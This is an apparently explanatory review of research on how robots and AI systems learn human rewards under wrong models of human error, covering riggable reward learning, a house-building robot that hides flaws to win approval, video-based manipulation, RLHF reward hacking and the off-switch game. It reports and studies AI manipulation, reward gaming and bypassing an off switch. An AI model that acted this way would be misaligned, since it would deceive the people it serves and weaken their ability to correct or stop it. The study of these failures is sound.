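Suppose a solution is worth 10 to her if she cares about the puzzle, giving a hint subtracts 1 from the reward, and the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that she cares. If it assumes that a person who cared would give up only 5 per cent of the time, and that anyone else would always give up, then seeing her give up lowers that probability to about 5 per cent, and the hint doesn't seem worth giving. But without a hint she would give up whether she cared or not, so the probability should have stayed at 50 per cent. The hint is then worth 5 on average, more than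 the 1 it subtracts. Giving it also lets the robot learn more about whether she cares, because what she does next will depend on that.

The participants found the remaining case the most worrying. A robot builds a house, which the human either approves or has torn down. The robot can build openly, which produces a flawless house four times in five, or it can hide any flaws, which always works. An approved house built openly is worth 10, and a torn-down house is worth nothing. An approved house built to hide any flaws is worth −100 if the human objects to being manipulated and 11 if she likes it.

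An optimal human who objected to manipulation would tear down a house with hidden flaws, but a real one doesn't notice the flaws and approves the house. The robot takes her approval as evidence that she likes being manipulated and keeps hiding flaws. At even odds, a robot that expected optimal play would value hiding at 5.5 and building openly at 8, so it would build a single house openly. But if it had several houses to build, it would hide the flaws once to see how she reacted.

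Here too, the correct likelihood leaves the odds even, because she would approve the house whatever she thought of manipulation. Hiding the flaws therefore has an expected value of (11 − 100)/2, or −44.5. Hiding them would be better than building openly only if the robot were more than 97 per cent sure that she liked manipulation.

In all three cases, the robot predicts her behaviour with one model and interprets it with another that contradicts the first. This violates Bayes' rule, under which the robot's average posterior, weighted by how likely it thinks each observation is, must equal its prior. Before the hotel breakfast, for example, the robot puts the probability that she prefers coffee at 66.7 per cent. It expects a 63 per cent chance of seeing her pick coffee, which would raise that probability to 95 per cent, and a 37 per cent chance of seeing her pick tea, which would lower it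 to 18 per cent. The weighted average is still 66.7 per cent. The house-builder violates the rule because it starts at even odds on whether she likes being manipulated, but already knows that she will approve and that her approval will persuade it that she does.

### When the robot can influence what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of failure in general. It considers an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it, and so may have a reason to steer the learning.

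In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Banking is easier, so a child who adopts it earns a reward of 10, while a child who adopts medicine earns 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it ends up with on average.

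A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever goal is right. The child still asks her, because that yields a reward of 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Yet asking the mother is worse by either goal alone. The researchers prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice when it acts optimally.

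Even an unriggable process can allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour is still rewarded for winning half the time, so the reversal doesn't change the average reward function. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

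To exclude this as well, the researchers define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and seen, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about its environment, but they can't affect which reward function goes with which environment. The child's process has this property if the parents are certain to agree, since asking either of them then reveals the same fact.

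The researchers tested these cases on a small grid where an agent could visit a parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent considered the two goals equally likely until it asked a parent, then adopted the first answer it heard. The other agent pursued the goal the mother would have named if it had gone straight to her, regardless of what it actually did.

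| What the parents will say | Reward the standard agent expects | Reward it really gets | Reward of the agent that pursues the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (agent knows) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (agent knows) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

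When the agent knows that the mother will say "banker", it still walks over to hear her say it, because its learning rule updates only on answers it hears, not on ones it can predict. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them and goes for the money, because under its rule banking keeps a probability of one half as long as it doesn't ask. When the parents may disagree, it asks the father because he is nearer.

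A Bayesian can reply that these agents aren't really learning about anything. The game defined by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fixes θ before anyone moves, so the robot's actions can help it learn θ but can't change θ. Armstrong and colleagues themselves compare uninfluenceable learning to Bayesian updating. A Bayesian child who knew what both parents would say would gain no information from asking, and so would have no reason to ask. By the same standard, the house-builder's learning is riggable only because the house-builder uses a likelihood it knows to be false.

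This is a good reply, but the designer must decide what the parents' answers are evidence of. If they are evidence about which career would suit the child, the designer must also decide how far to trust each parent when they disagree. Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It can't choose its own goal this way if the goal is the reward someone would have written had the agent never been switched on.

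The researchers also acknowledge a drawback of uninfluenceable learning processes. Designers must settle a great deal beforehand, because a process that people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable. They would even have to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Yet robots learn rewards because people are bad at specifying such things in advance.

### Manipulation that she endorses

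Fixing θ in advance does not always prevent manipulation. In *When the AI closes a door it opens a window*, Armstrong describes a woman in a room with a closed window. She values a closed window at 2 and an open one at 1. A robot could suggest a video about mountain climbing, which would make her think of fresh air and value an open window at 4. Or it could suggest that she look up the local pollution, which would frighten her into valuing a closed window at 3. The robot does best by suggesting the video. She opens the window and is pleased with the result, so asking her afterwards wouldn't help.

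A Bayesian robot can describe all this without supposing that θ changed, by treating her as having a single reward function in which an open window is worth 1 if she hasn't seen the video and 4 if she has. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* calls this a compound reward. Described this way, the robot is only learning a fact about her, so its learning is formally uninfluenceable. In practice, though, its first action determines which part of the compound she will pursue, and it has a reason to choose the part that yields more reward.

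Her behaviour can't show the robot which part that is. If all the values she holds after watching the video were ten times larger, she would still act the same way. So the robot's prior determines whether the video is worth showing. Armstrong considers rescaling the two parts so that neither has an advantage, but the robot would first have to recognise which rewards are compounds. Which rewards count as compounds depends on how we describe them, because we can also write each simple reward as a mixture of two compound ones.

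Armstrong discussed versions of the problem with Hadfield-Menell and Jan Leike, who did not see it as a major one. One objection was that the video is obviously manipulative, and that a robot looking for her true reward shouldn't interfere with its own evidence. Armstrong replies that the robot can recognise this only if it has the right error model. If it assumes that she never errs, it will accept her new value as true and won't see the video as manipulative. If it allows for too much error, it might conclude that she preferred the window open all along and never showed it. It needs a model on which an open window is worth about the same to her with or without the video.

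A joint prior can include that model, but that may not be enough. As with the manipulative advert, the robot may still act on the hypothesis that predicts more reward. If it thinks the open window is equally likely to be worth 4 or 1 after the video, showing her the video has an expected value of 2.5, compared with 2 for leaving the window closed.

A comment on *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* suggests that the game has no place for anything hidden in the human's mind except θ, because both players see the whole state of the world. The game could be extended with a hidden state that the robot's actions can alter. The robot could then suppose that the video changes her mood but not θ. This extension lets ordinary Bayesian updating represent manipulation, but someone still has to specify which effects of the video belong to her mood and which to her reward. A separate comment accepts Armstrong's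 criticism of CIRL but considers the failings minor, whereas Armstrong sees the problem as fundamental. That comment also asks how anyone could expect a robot to work out what a person wants if she can't do so herself.

Armstrong makes two further suggestions in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. One is to let the human's higher-level preferences decide what counts as a bias. If she procrastinates but wishes she didn't, the robot should treat the procrastination as an error. This could give designers a principled way to choose error models, though a robot that asks about such wishes can influence the answers by choosing which questions to ask. The other is to learn only from data that the robot can't affect, such as her behaviour over the past year. The robot would then try to serve the reward she had during that year, so showing her a video would not help it.

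Relying on old data also limits what the robot can learn. The coffee-drinker's records for the past year may contain nothing but coffee, and then the robot stays at 2/3. To learn more, it would have to interrupt her habit, which means influencing what she does. Taking her to a hotel for one night seems a fair test of what she likes. Serving her nothing but tea for a month might give her a taste for it, and the robot can tell these two interventions apart only if its model allows for her tastes to change in this way.

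### Doubting the feedback and the way the robot interprets it

So far, the robot has been uncertain about whether her choices reflect her reward, but not about the likelihoods it uses to interpret them. In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski proposes a system that could be uncertain about those likelihoods too. His main example is a child learning a language from people who make mistakes. The child has to work out which usage is correct. Teachers and dictionaries help but are sometimes wrong, and even fluent speakers can't state all the rules.

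Demski separates this from learning values, because norms result from complicated negotiations between people and may not maximise anything. His proposal could therefore work without a true θ. It would also let a system revise its interpretation of old feedback, which he thinks is necessary because any piece of feedback may be wrong.

Ordinary updating can do some of this. Suppose a robot brings the woman tea and she says "no". The robot initially assumes that she is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, and equally likely to be judging the choice of drink or its strength. If she is judging the choice, a coffee-lover would say "no" to tea 90 per cent of the time and a tea-lover 10 per cent. If she is judging the strength, either would say it half the time. Her "no" therefore raises the probability that she prefers coffee to 70 per cent. If the robot later learns that she was judging the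 strength, the probability returns to 50 per cent, but if she was judging the choice, it rises to 90.

But the robot needs a likelihood for the later evidence too. If she explains what she meant, it has to interpret the explanation, which it might also misinterpret. Designers can make each layer of interpretation uncertain, but only by specifying another layer above it. Demski wants a system that can learn at every level and apply lessons from one level to the others, since people can give direct feedback on only a few levels.

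Demski accepts that a Bayesian can in principle learn from unreliable feedback if the prior is right. A designer could try to learn the prior from people, but Demski expects this to work mostly but not completely, because people don't fully endorse their own reactions.

He also demands that people be able to correct how a system thinks as well as what it does. Suppose the robot assigns a 60 per cent probability to a sensible account of the woman, and 20 per cent each to two nearly identical accounts on which she secretly enjoys being manipulated. She objects to one of these two, and the robot deletes it. The remaining probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so the other bad account rises from 20 to 25 per cent, although a person would have understood that her objection applied to both.

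A designer could add a second set of hypotheses about which accounts of her are bad, so that one objection would count against similar accounts. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski's follow-up, points out that people would then have no way to object to the second set, which might be just as bad. It also notes that although a Bayesian can update on any statement, the known guarantees for ideal Bayesian learners cover only how well they predict their observations, not how well they learn from objections to their hypotheses.

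In the discussion below that post, Demski describes hypotheses that also judge one another. An observation would change a hypothesis's probability directly, and then again as the hypotheses that approve or disapprove of it gained or lost probability. He suspects this would have to violate Bayes' rule and says it is unclear how it should work.

Uncertainty about the true reward may not conflict with ordinary Bayesian updating. If a joint prior covers both what the coffee-drinker wants and which hypotheses deserve trust, a single application of Bayes' rule accounts for every indirect effect. It is harder to say whether anyone can write down such a prior when a hypothesis has implications for its own trustworthiness. The coffee-drinker's robot doesn't need one, because its designer can list the few ways her choices might mislead it. Demski's proposal matters more when nobody can make that list.

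His own first attempt at such a system shows how difficult this is. It used one procedure to choose both its actions and the standards for judging them, so people could give feedback on either. But someone still had to translate each piece of feedback into an update, and the system could not revise that translation later, whatever else it learned.

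## What does the robot conclude when its model of human error is wrong?

A robot that learns a woman's reward and her errors together can stay suitably unsure of both, as long as one of its hypotheses describes her correctly. If none does, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among them, so more data can make the robot certain of the wrong reward.

### Certain of the wrong drink

Suppose a woman prefers tea, but the coffee is nearer and she takes it 70 per cent of the time. The robot ignores where the drinks are and assumes she picks her preferred drink 90 per cent of the time. It starts with even odds that she prefers coffee. Each coffee she takes multiplies those odds by 9, and each tea divides them by 9. After 14 coffees and 6 teas, the robot's odds that she prefers coffee are 9^8 to one, or about 43 million to one.

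She takes coffee 70 per cent of the time, but the robot expects a coffee-lover to take it 90 per cent of the time and a tea-lover 10 per cent. Both hypotheses are wrong, but the coffee hypothesis is closer. Statisticians measure the error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each choice she might make, they divide its real probability by its probability under the hypothesis, take the natural logarithm, and average the results, weighted by how often she makes each choice. A perfect hypothesis scores 0. The coffee hypothesis scores 0.15 and the tea hypothesis 1.03, so the odds on coffee grow by a factor of about 2.4 in a typical morning.

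*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, even if none of them is true. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that it gathers near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the process that produced the data. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior becomes certain of a single hypothesis.

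The posterior doesn't always settle, however. If the woman took coffee exactly half the time, both hypotheses would fit her equally badly. The odds would rise or fall by a factor of 9 each morning, and the robot would spend long stretches almost certain that she prefers coffee and others almost certain that she prefers tea.

The posterior doesn't show the robot that its model is wrong, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. A separate check of how well the model fits the observed choices could reveal the error. A coffee-lover who slipped one morning in ten would take tea on six or more of 20 mornings only about 1 per cent of the time. After 100 mornings with 30 teas, the chance of at least that many would be below one in ten million, yet the robot's odds that the person prefers coffee would have risen to about 10^38 to one.

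A wrong model doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. If the woman took the nearer coffee only 40 per cent of the time, the robot would still be badly wrong about how often she slips, but it would correctly become certain that she prefers tea. In this example, the robot settles on the wrong preference only if she takes the worse drink more than half the time.

The robot also acts on its beliefs, and its actions can change the evidence it learns from. If it thought she liked coffee and moved the coffee even closer, she might take it still more often. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study agents who act while they learn from a model that may be wrong, and point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that the agents' actions sometimes never converge.

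### Wrong models in a cooking game

Malik and colleagues, who relaxed the assumption that the human in CIRL chooses optimally, also tested robots that expected the wrong kind of human. In a simulated kitchen with three ingredients, the robot again had to work out which of four recipes the human wanted. They varied whether the human taught the robot through her choices and whether she was perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational ("noisy" in the table). They trained robots to expect each of the four combinations and counted how often the team cooked the right recipe.

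| How the human really behaves | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect non-teacher | Robot expects a noisy non-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, perfectly rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, perfectly rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

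The human's behaviour affected the results much more than the robot's model of it. When a noisy human taught, three of the four robots got 96 or 97 per cent of the recipes right, including one that didn't expect to be taught. When a noisy human did not teach, even the robot with the right model scored only 48 per cent, and the others between 36 and 41.

A two-recipe version of the game suggests why the robot's wrong model of human error does less harm when the human teaches. The robot starts by preparing meat, which both the sandwich and the tomato soup need. A human who isn't teaching may then add bread, which also belongs in both. A teacher who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, since bread could be mistaken for the start of a soup. Her actions distinguish the recipes so clearly that the robot can misjudge how noisy she is and still infer the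 right one. The robot that expected a noisy non-teacher did worse, probably because it attributed too much of the human's behaviour to chance.

These wrong models were all fairly mild, since they concerned only noise and teaching. In a follow-up, Malik and colleagues biased some simulated humans by rewarding them with 0.25 each time they waited. This could easily mislead a robot that treats waiting as a signal, but teams in which the human taught still did better and coped better with her errors. The experiment tested only one bias, however, and involved no real people.

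It is less clear whether real people teach. In what Malik and colleagues call a very preliminary study, 12 people played the game with two virtual robots, one trained to expect teaching and one trained with standard IRL. The robot that expected teaching was clearly more successful only when there were five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 preferred it, but the researchers had told them which robot was the "student". Many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both robots, and one said she always picked the ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes fastest. If people teach without being asked, robots are safer from modelling errors than we would expect from standard IRL, at least in short games like this one.

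Lawrence Chan, Critch and Dragan showed that known biases can help a robot learn. They also compared a robot that had the right model of each irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. They found that the wrong assumption harmed learning far more than any of the irrationalities did when the robot modelled them correctly.

In one example, a walker on a grid looks at most four steps ahead. There is one reward at the bottom and another at the top, but she sees only the one at the bottom, so she walks to it. A robot that thinks she can see both concludes that the reward at the top can't be much bigger than the one at the bottom.

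In the cooking game, a robot could misjudge how noisy the human's choices are and still take a tomato as a sign that the human wants soup. But the short-sighted walker's error changes which reward best explains her path, and the nearer coffee has the same effect in the tea-drinker's case.

### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state this difference as a theorem. Suppose a robot assumes Boltzmann rationality and has unlimited data. It will learn a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the human's best action in every situation is also her most likely one, and she takes every action at least occasionally. The guarantee fails if her best action is not the most likely one, so it covers a tea-lover who chooses coffee over tea 40 per cent of the time, but not one who does so 70 per cent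 of the time.

The robot needs a correct ranking of all policies if it has to compare ones that aren't optimal, for example because the best one is unavailable. The Boltzmann model provides this ranking only if the human is Boltzmann-rational, though the robot's value for β can be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that a model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any misspecification.

A wrong β is more harmful in practice than this result may suggest. If a woman picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, a robot that assumes β = 1 infers that tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee, but one that assumes β = 5 infers a difference of only 0.2. If fetching tea carried a known penalty of 0.5, only the robot that assumed β = 1 would fetch it. A wrong β can also reverse the robot's conclusion when it combines several kinds of feedback, as with the dieter's cake.

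Recent tests still concentrate on errors of this kind. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns rewards from several types of feedback at once, includes a robustness test where people's comparisons are almost random (β = 0.01) but the learner models them as nearly rational (β = 5). The other variations add noise to demonstrations or ratings, or give the learner an incorrect model of how readily people stop the robot. None of them tests a systematic error, such as a woman reliably taking the worse drink because it is nearer.

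### Do small errors in the model stay small?

The robot's models of the human considered so far have been wrong by a wide margin. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model will give a nearly correct reward. Their robot picks the single θ that makes the data most likely, and they measure the error in its human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

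The first result is negative. For any task with continuous actions, any data and any human model, a human can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still mislead the robot so badly that the squared error in its estimate of θ is more than half the largest possible.

Hong and colleagues construct this human by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions the robot saw. In their example, she picks a number between 0 and 1, and a small θ means that she wants low numbers. People with a θ below 0.001 behave as the model predicts, except that they are a billion times more likely to pick a number from one tiny interval. If that interval lies near 1 and the robot sees a number from it, the robot will infer that she wants high numbers. The model is still almost perfect on average, because the interval can be as narrow as we like. They think such a person is unlikely to exist,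 since she would strongly prefer one number and be indifferent to its neighbours.

Their second result is positive. Under an extra condition, the expected squared error in θ is at most

(2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between what she does and what the model predicts for someone with her θ, in the situations she actually meets. The constant c measures how sharply the evidence separates one θ from its neighbours. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward.

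The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ increases, it never becomes more attractive again as θ increases further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should not make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues expect many natural biases to satisfy this condition, but they give a simple navigation problem that doesn't. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

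They tested the bound on simulated people who walked through small grids and either underestimated the chance of being knocked off course or cared too little about later rewards. In all three grids, small errors in the robot's model led to small errors in the reward it inferred. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, for players who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

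Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten real players, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a program to imitate these players and used it as the true human in their tests. The robot's model of the human began as a near-perfect player, and the researchers mixed in more and more of the imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model improved, with no sudden failures. But mixing in the correct model guarantees that each new version is better than the last, and researchers trying to understand people's biases have no such guarantee. The robot also had to infer only a single number in each test, such as the position of the landing pad.

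In the tea-drinker example, a better model of error can correct the robot's conclusion even if the model is still inaccurate. Suppose the robot raises its estimate of how often a tea-lover takes the nearer coffee from 10 per cent to 60. The true figure is 70, but after the same 14 coffees and 6 teas the robot now favours tea by 14 to one. Because the robot is choosing between only two answers, its conclusion doesn't improve gradually. It continues to favour coffee until its estimate reaches about 43 per cent.

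### Why two sets of theorems seem to disagree

Hong and colleagues also show that if the human is wrong about how her actions affect the world, or discounts later rewards more than the robot thinks, the divergence between her behaviour and the robot's model of it is at most proportional to the size of the error.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if the robot is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions affect the world, the reward it learns is not guaranteed to be close to the true one. In their earlier paper, they had presumed that a nearly right discount factor would lead to similar policies.

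A tiny error in the discount factor the robot assumes can cause a large error in the reward it infers. Suppose an action costs a woman 100 now and pays her 111.11 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later payment is worth 100 now, so the action is worth nothing overall. If her discount factor is actually 0.91, the action is worth about 1.1 to her, or about 111 if the amounts are a hundred times larger. A robot that assumes 0.9 will see her eagerly take a deal it thinks is worthless to her, and will have to infer some other reward to explain her choice. That inferred reward can be arbitrarily large because the amounts have no limit.

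Both sets of theorems can be right because they make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with very large positive and negative rewards that almost cancel out. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify one θ if the robot had the right model, and in their tests θ is a single number, which cannot represent large rewards that cancel in this way. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the true reward must then be among those that remain. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats errors in the human model together with ambiguity about which reward is correct.

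The two groups also measure error in the reward differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny for opposite preferences and huge for identical ones. Suppose she values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0. Swapping the two values reverses her preference, yet the distance is tiny. Multiplying both by 1,000 gives a much larger distance, although she still prefers tea. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores scale and is 0 only if two rewards rank all policies the same way.

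Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the scale of rewards, which makes their guarantee harder to achieve. They prove that for the Boltzmann model, and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, very different rewards can lead to almost the same behaviour. For example, with β = 1, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. A slight error in the model or the data could lead the robot to confuse them. By Skalse and Abate's measure this is a serious failure, although the person would lose only 0.01 in reward per cup. The theorem also covers sets of rewards that are all the same size, so the problem isn't limited to cases where little is at stake. They acknowledge that their measure is strict and that weaker guarantees may be possible.

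The positive bounds can also be too loose to guarantee, on their own, that the robot learns a useful reward. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and a human whose discount factor is 0.89 when the robot assumes 0.9, Hong and colleagues' formula allows a divergence of up to 7.3. The tea-drinker's robot, which was completely wrong about her, had a divergence of 1.03. The real divergence may be much smaller than the limit, as it was in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

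Neither group thinks a good human model is enough by itself. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that better models will help when the possible rewards are few and simple. For richer rewards, Skalse and Abate advise caution and careful checks of what the robot has learned.

### Acting on the wrong reward

The cost of a wrong reward depends partly on how hard the robot pursues it. Developers of language models face this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers and then train the language model to score well on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a flawed reward as a mixture,

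r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is some irrelevant feature that people's judgements happened to reward, and α is the weight on the real thing. After training, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ means harder training.

Suppose a short answer is acceptable, a padded one is not, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. Let α be 0.4, and let s be 1 for padding and 0 otherwise. The short answer then scores 0.4 and the padded one 0.6. The model gives the padded answer 55 per cent of the time when λ = 1 and 88 per cent of the time when λ = 0.1. Training harder therefore makes the answers worse, even though the reward partly reflects what people want.

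*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise treats exploiting flawed rewards as a problem of acting on a misspecified model. A reward model can match people's past judgements but be unreliable for the unusual answers that training leads to. One remedy is to penalise answers whose reward is uncertain, but this depends on accurate estimates of that uncertainty. The tea-drinker's robot would barely penalise coffee, because it has almost no uncertainty left.

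### Giving the evidence less weight

Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule, as the statistician Peter Grünwald does in his "safe Bayes", can keep the robot from becoming so certain. With an exponent of 0.1, the robot's odds on coffee after 14 coffees and 6 teas fall from 43 million to one to 9^0.8, or about 5.8 to one. Bervoets, Faure and Renou, who work in the setting Berk introduced, also identify a way departing from Bayes' rule may help someone who learns alone.

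However, the robot still favours the wrong drink. With this exponent, ten mornings count as much as one did before, so after 200 mornings in the same proportions the odds are back to 43 million to one. The exponent also doesn't reduce the number of cups needed to change the robot's mind. With or without it, after the first 20 mornings she would have to take tea eight more times than coffee from then on to bring the odds back to even.

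Discounting is more useful if the robot applies it only to the evidence it has reason to doubt. Suppose the woman then says that she prefers tea, and both robots count her statement at full strength, as 9 to 1 in favour of tea. The robot that discounted her choices now gives a 61 per cent chance that she prefers tea. The robot that took her choices at face value still puts the odds at almost 5 million to one in favour of coffee. But discounting only her choices assumes that the designer knew they were less reliable than her statements.

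### Letting the robot doubt its hypotheses

The robot could also estimate her reliability from her choices. Suppose it starts by assuming that she picks her preferred drink somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent of the time, with every value equally likely. After 14 coffees and 6 teas, it favours coffee by about 25 to one, which is much less extreme than 43 million to one. But the robot has also lost its best chance of noticing the problem, because a coffee-lover who is 70 per cent reliable fits her behaviour perfectly. The check that gave a 1 per cent chance before would now show nothing unusual.

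Inferring β works better when no hypothesis explains the human's behaviour well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use it for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The robot scores its movements by a weighted sum of features, such as the arm's height above the table, and changes the weights after each push. If a woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her, but the robot has no feature for distance from people, it may detect only that the arm is now lower and wrongly learn that she wants the arm close to the table.

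Their robot first asks whether there was an easier way to get the same result. It calculates the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, compares it with her actual push u, and estimates

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. Suppose k is 7 and her push has a squared size of 10. If the smallest push that would do has a squared size of 9, β is 3.5, and she probably meant to lower the arm. If a push of squared size 1 would have been enough, β is about 0.4, and she was probably correcting something else. The robot turns β into a probability that the push was relevant to its features, and learns less from pushes that probably were not.

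Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a robot arm carrying a cup, to see what values of β to expect. The estimates of β were significantly higher when people corrected a feature the robot knew about (p = 0.0017).

They then ran a user study, also with 12 people, most of whom had technical backgrounds. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In each pair, the robot could represent the feature that needed correcting in one task but not in the other. Each person worked with both a robot that treated every push as reliable and one that estimated β.

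When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β significantly reduced its regret (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, estimating β made no detectable difference, so the extra caution did not noticeably slow its learning. People also reported that the robot that estimated β learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach. But they were no more likely to feel that it had done the task as they wanted or understood what they wanted.

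The last finding is not surprising, because the robot avoids learning the wrong preference but still doesn't learn the right one. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), describes a person who keeps pushing a robot to hold a coffee mug upright, when the robot can learn only preferences about distance from the table. A robot that trusts every push learns preferences about distance that the person doesn't have, and its behaviour swings back and forth. Estimating β greatly reduces this, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright.

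The method detects only pushes that are inefficient for every goal on the robot's list, so it can miss the mistakes of a biased person who pushes very efficiently. If she misjudges the height of the cup and pushes it straight down, her β will be high, and the robot will trust her mistake. The tea-drinker takes the coffee because it is easier to reach, so the robot finds nothing inefficient in her movement.

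The robot could also consider the hypothesis that it doesn't understand her, which treats her as equally likely to take either drink. If this hypothesis starts with the same probability as each of the other two, then after 14 coffees and 6 teas its probability is 81 per cent, and the probability that she prefers coffee is 19 per cent. The robot would then have good reason to look for other evidence. But if a stronger bias had led her to take 16 coffees and 4 teas, the robot would again be 95 per cent sure that she prefers coffee, so a stronger bias is both more harmful and easier to mistake for a preference.

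### Adding more models of the human

The most direct fix is to add the missing explanation. Suppose the robot also considers that, whatever she prefers, she may take the nearer drink 70 per cent of the time. It now has four hypotheses, like the robot that allowed for habit. If they start out equally likely, then after the same 20 mornings the robot is only 51 per cent sure that she prefers coffee. To learn more, it again has to see her choose in a different situation.

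This works only if the robot's hypotheses include the right explanation. Suppose she prefers tea but takes coffee 70 per cent of the time because a colleague always does, and distance has no effect. The robot moves the tea closer to test whether distance matters, and over the next 20 mornings she again takes 14 coffees and 6 teas. Neither distance hypothesis predicted this, so the robot becomes 74 per cent sure that she prefers coffee. After another 20 mornings like these, it is 99 per cent sure, even though it considered a bias and ran a sensible experiment to test for it.

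## Should the robot defer to a human who makes mistakes?

A robot that wrongly believes a woman prefers coffee does little harm if she can stop it from pouring. But a robot that allows for human error may think she is stopping it by mistake. Deferring means accepting her decision, even if she decides to switch the robot off. Whether the robot should defer depends on how likely each of them is to be wrong.

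### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice in an assistance game with a single decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
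- tell her its plan and wait, after which she either lets it act (worth U) or switches it off (worth 0).

A perfectly rational human stops the robot only if U, the action's value to the human, is negative. If the robot waits for the human's decision, it therefore takes the action whenever it is good and is stopped whenever it is bad, so neither acting immediately nor switching itself off can be worth more on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure that the action is good.

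This works because her decision gives the robot information about U. If the switch might instead be hit by lightning, which was equally likely whatever the value of U, the robot would have no reason to leave the switch exposed. It would do better to act if the average value of U was positive and to switch itself off if it was negative.

### How much human error the robot can tolerate

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and p is at least 1/2. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p). Waiting for a perfect human is worth 10p, because she blocks the action whenever it is bad, so waiting gains the robot 10(1 − p).

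Now suppose she decides wrongly with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth

10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε).

This is more than 20p − 10 only if ε is less than 1 − p.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, perfect human | Value of waiting, human wrong 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot should act |
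|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
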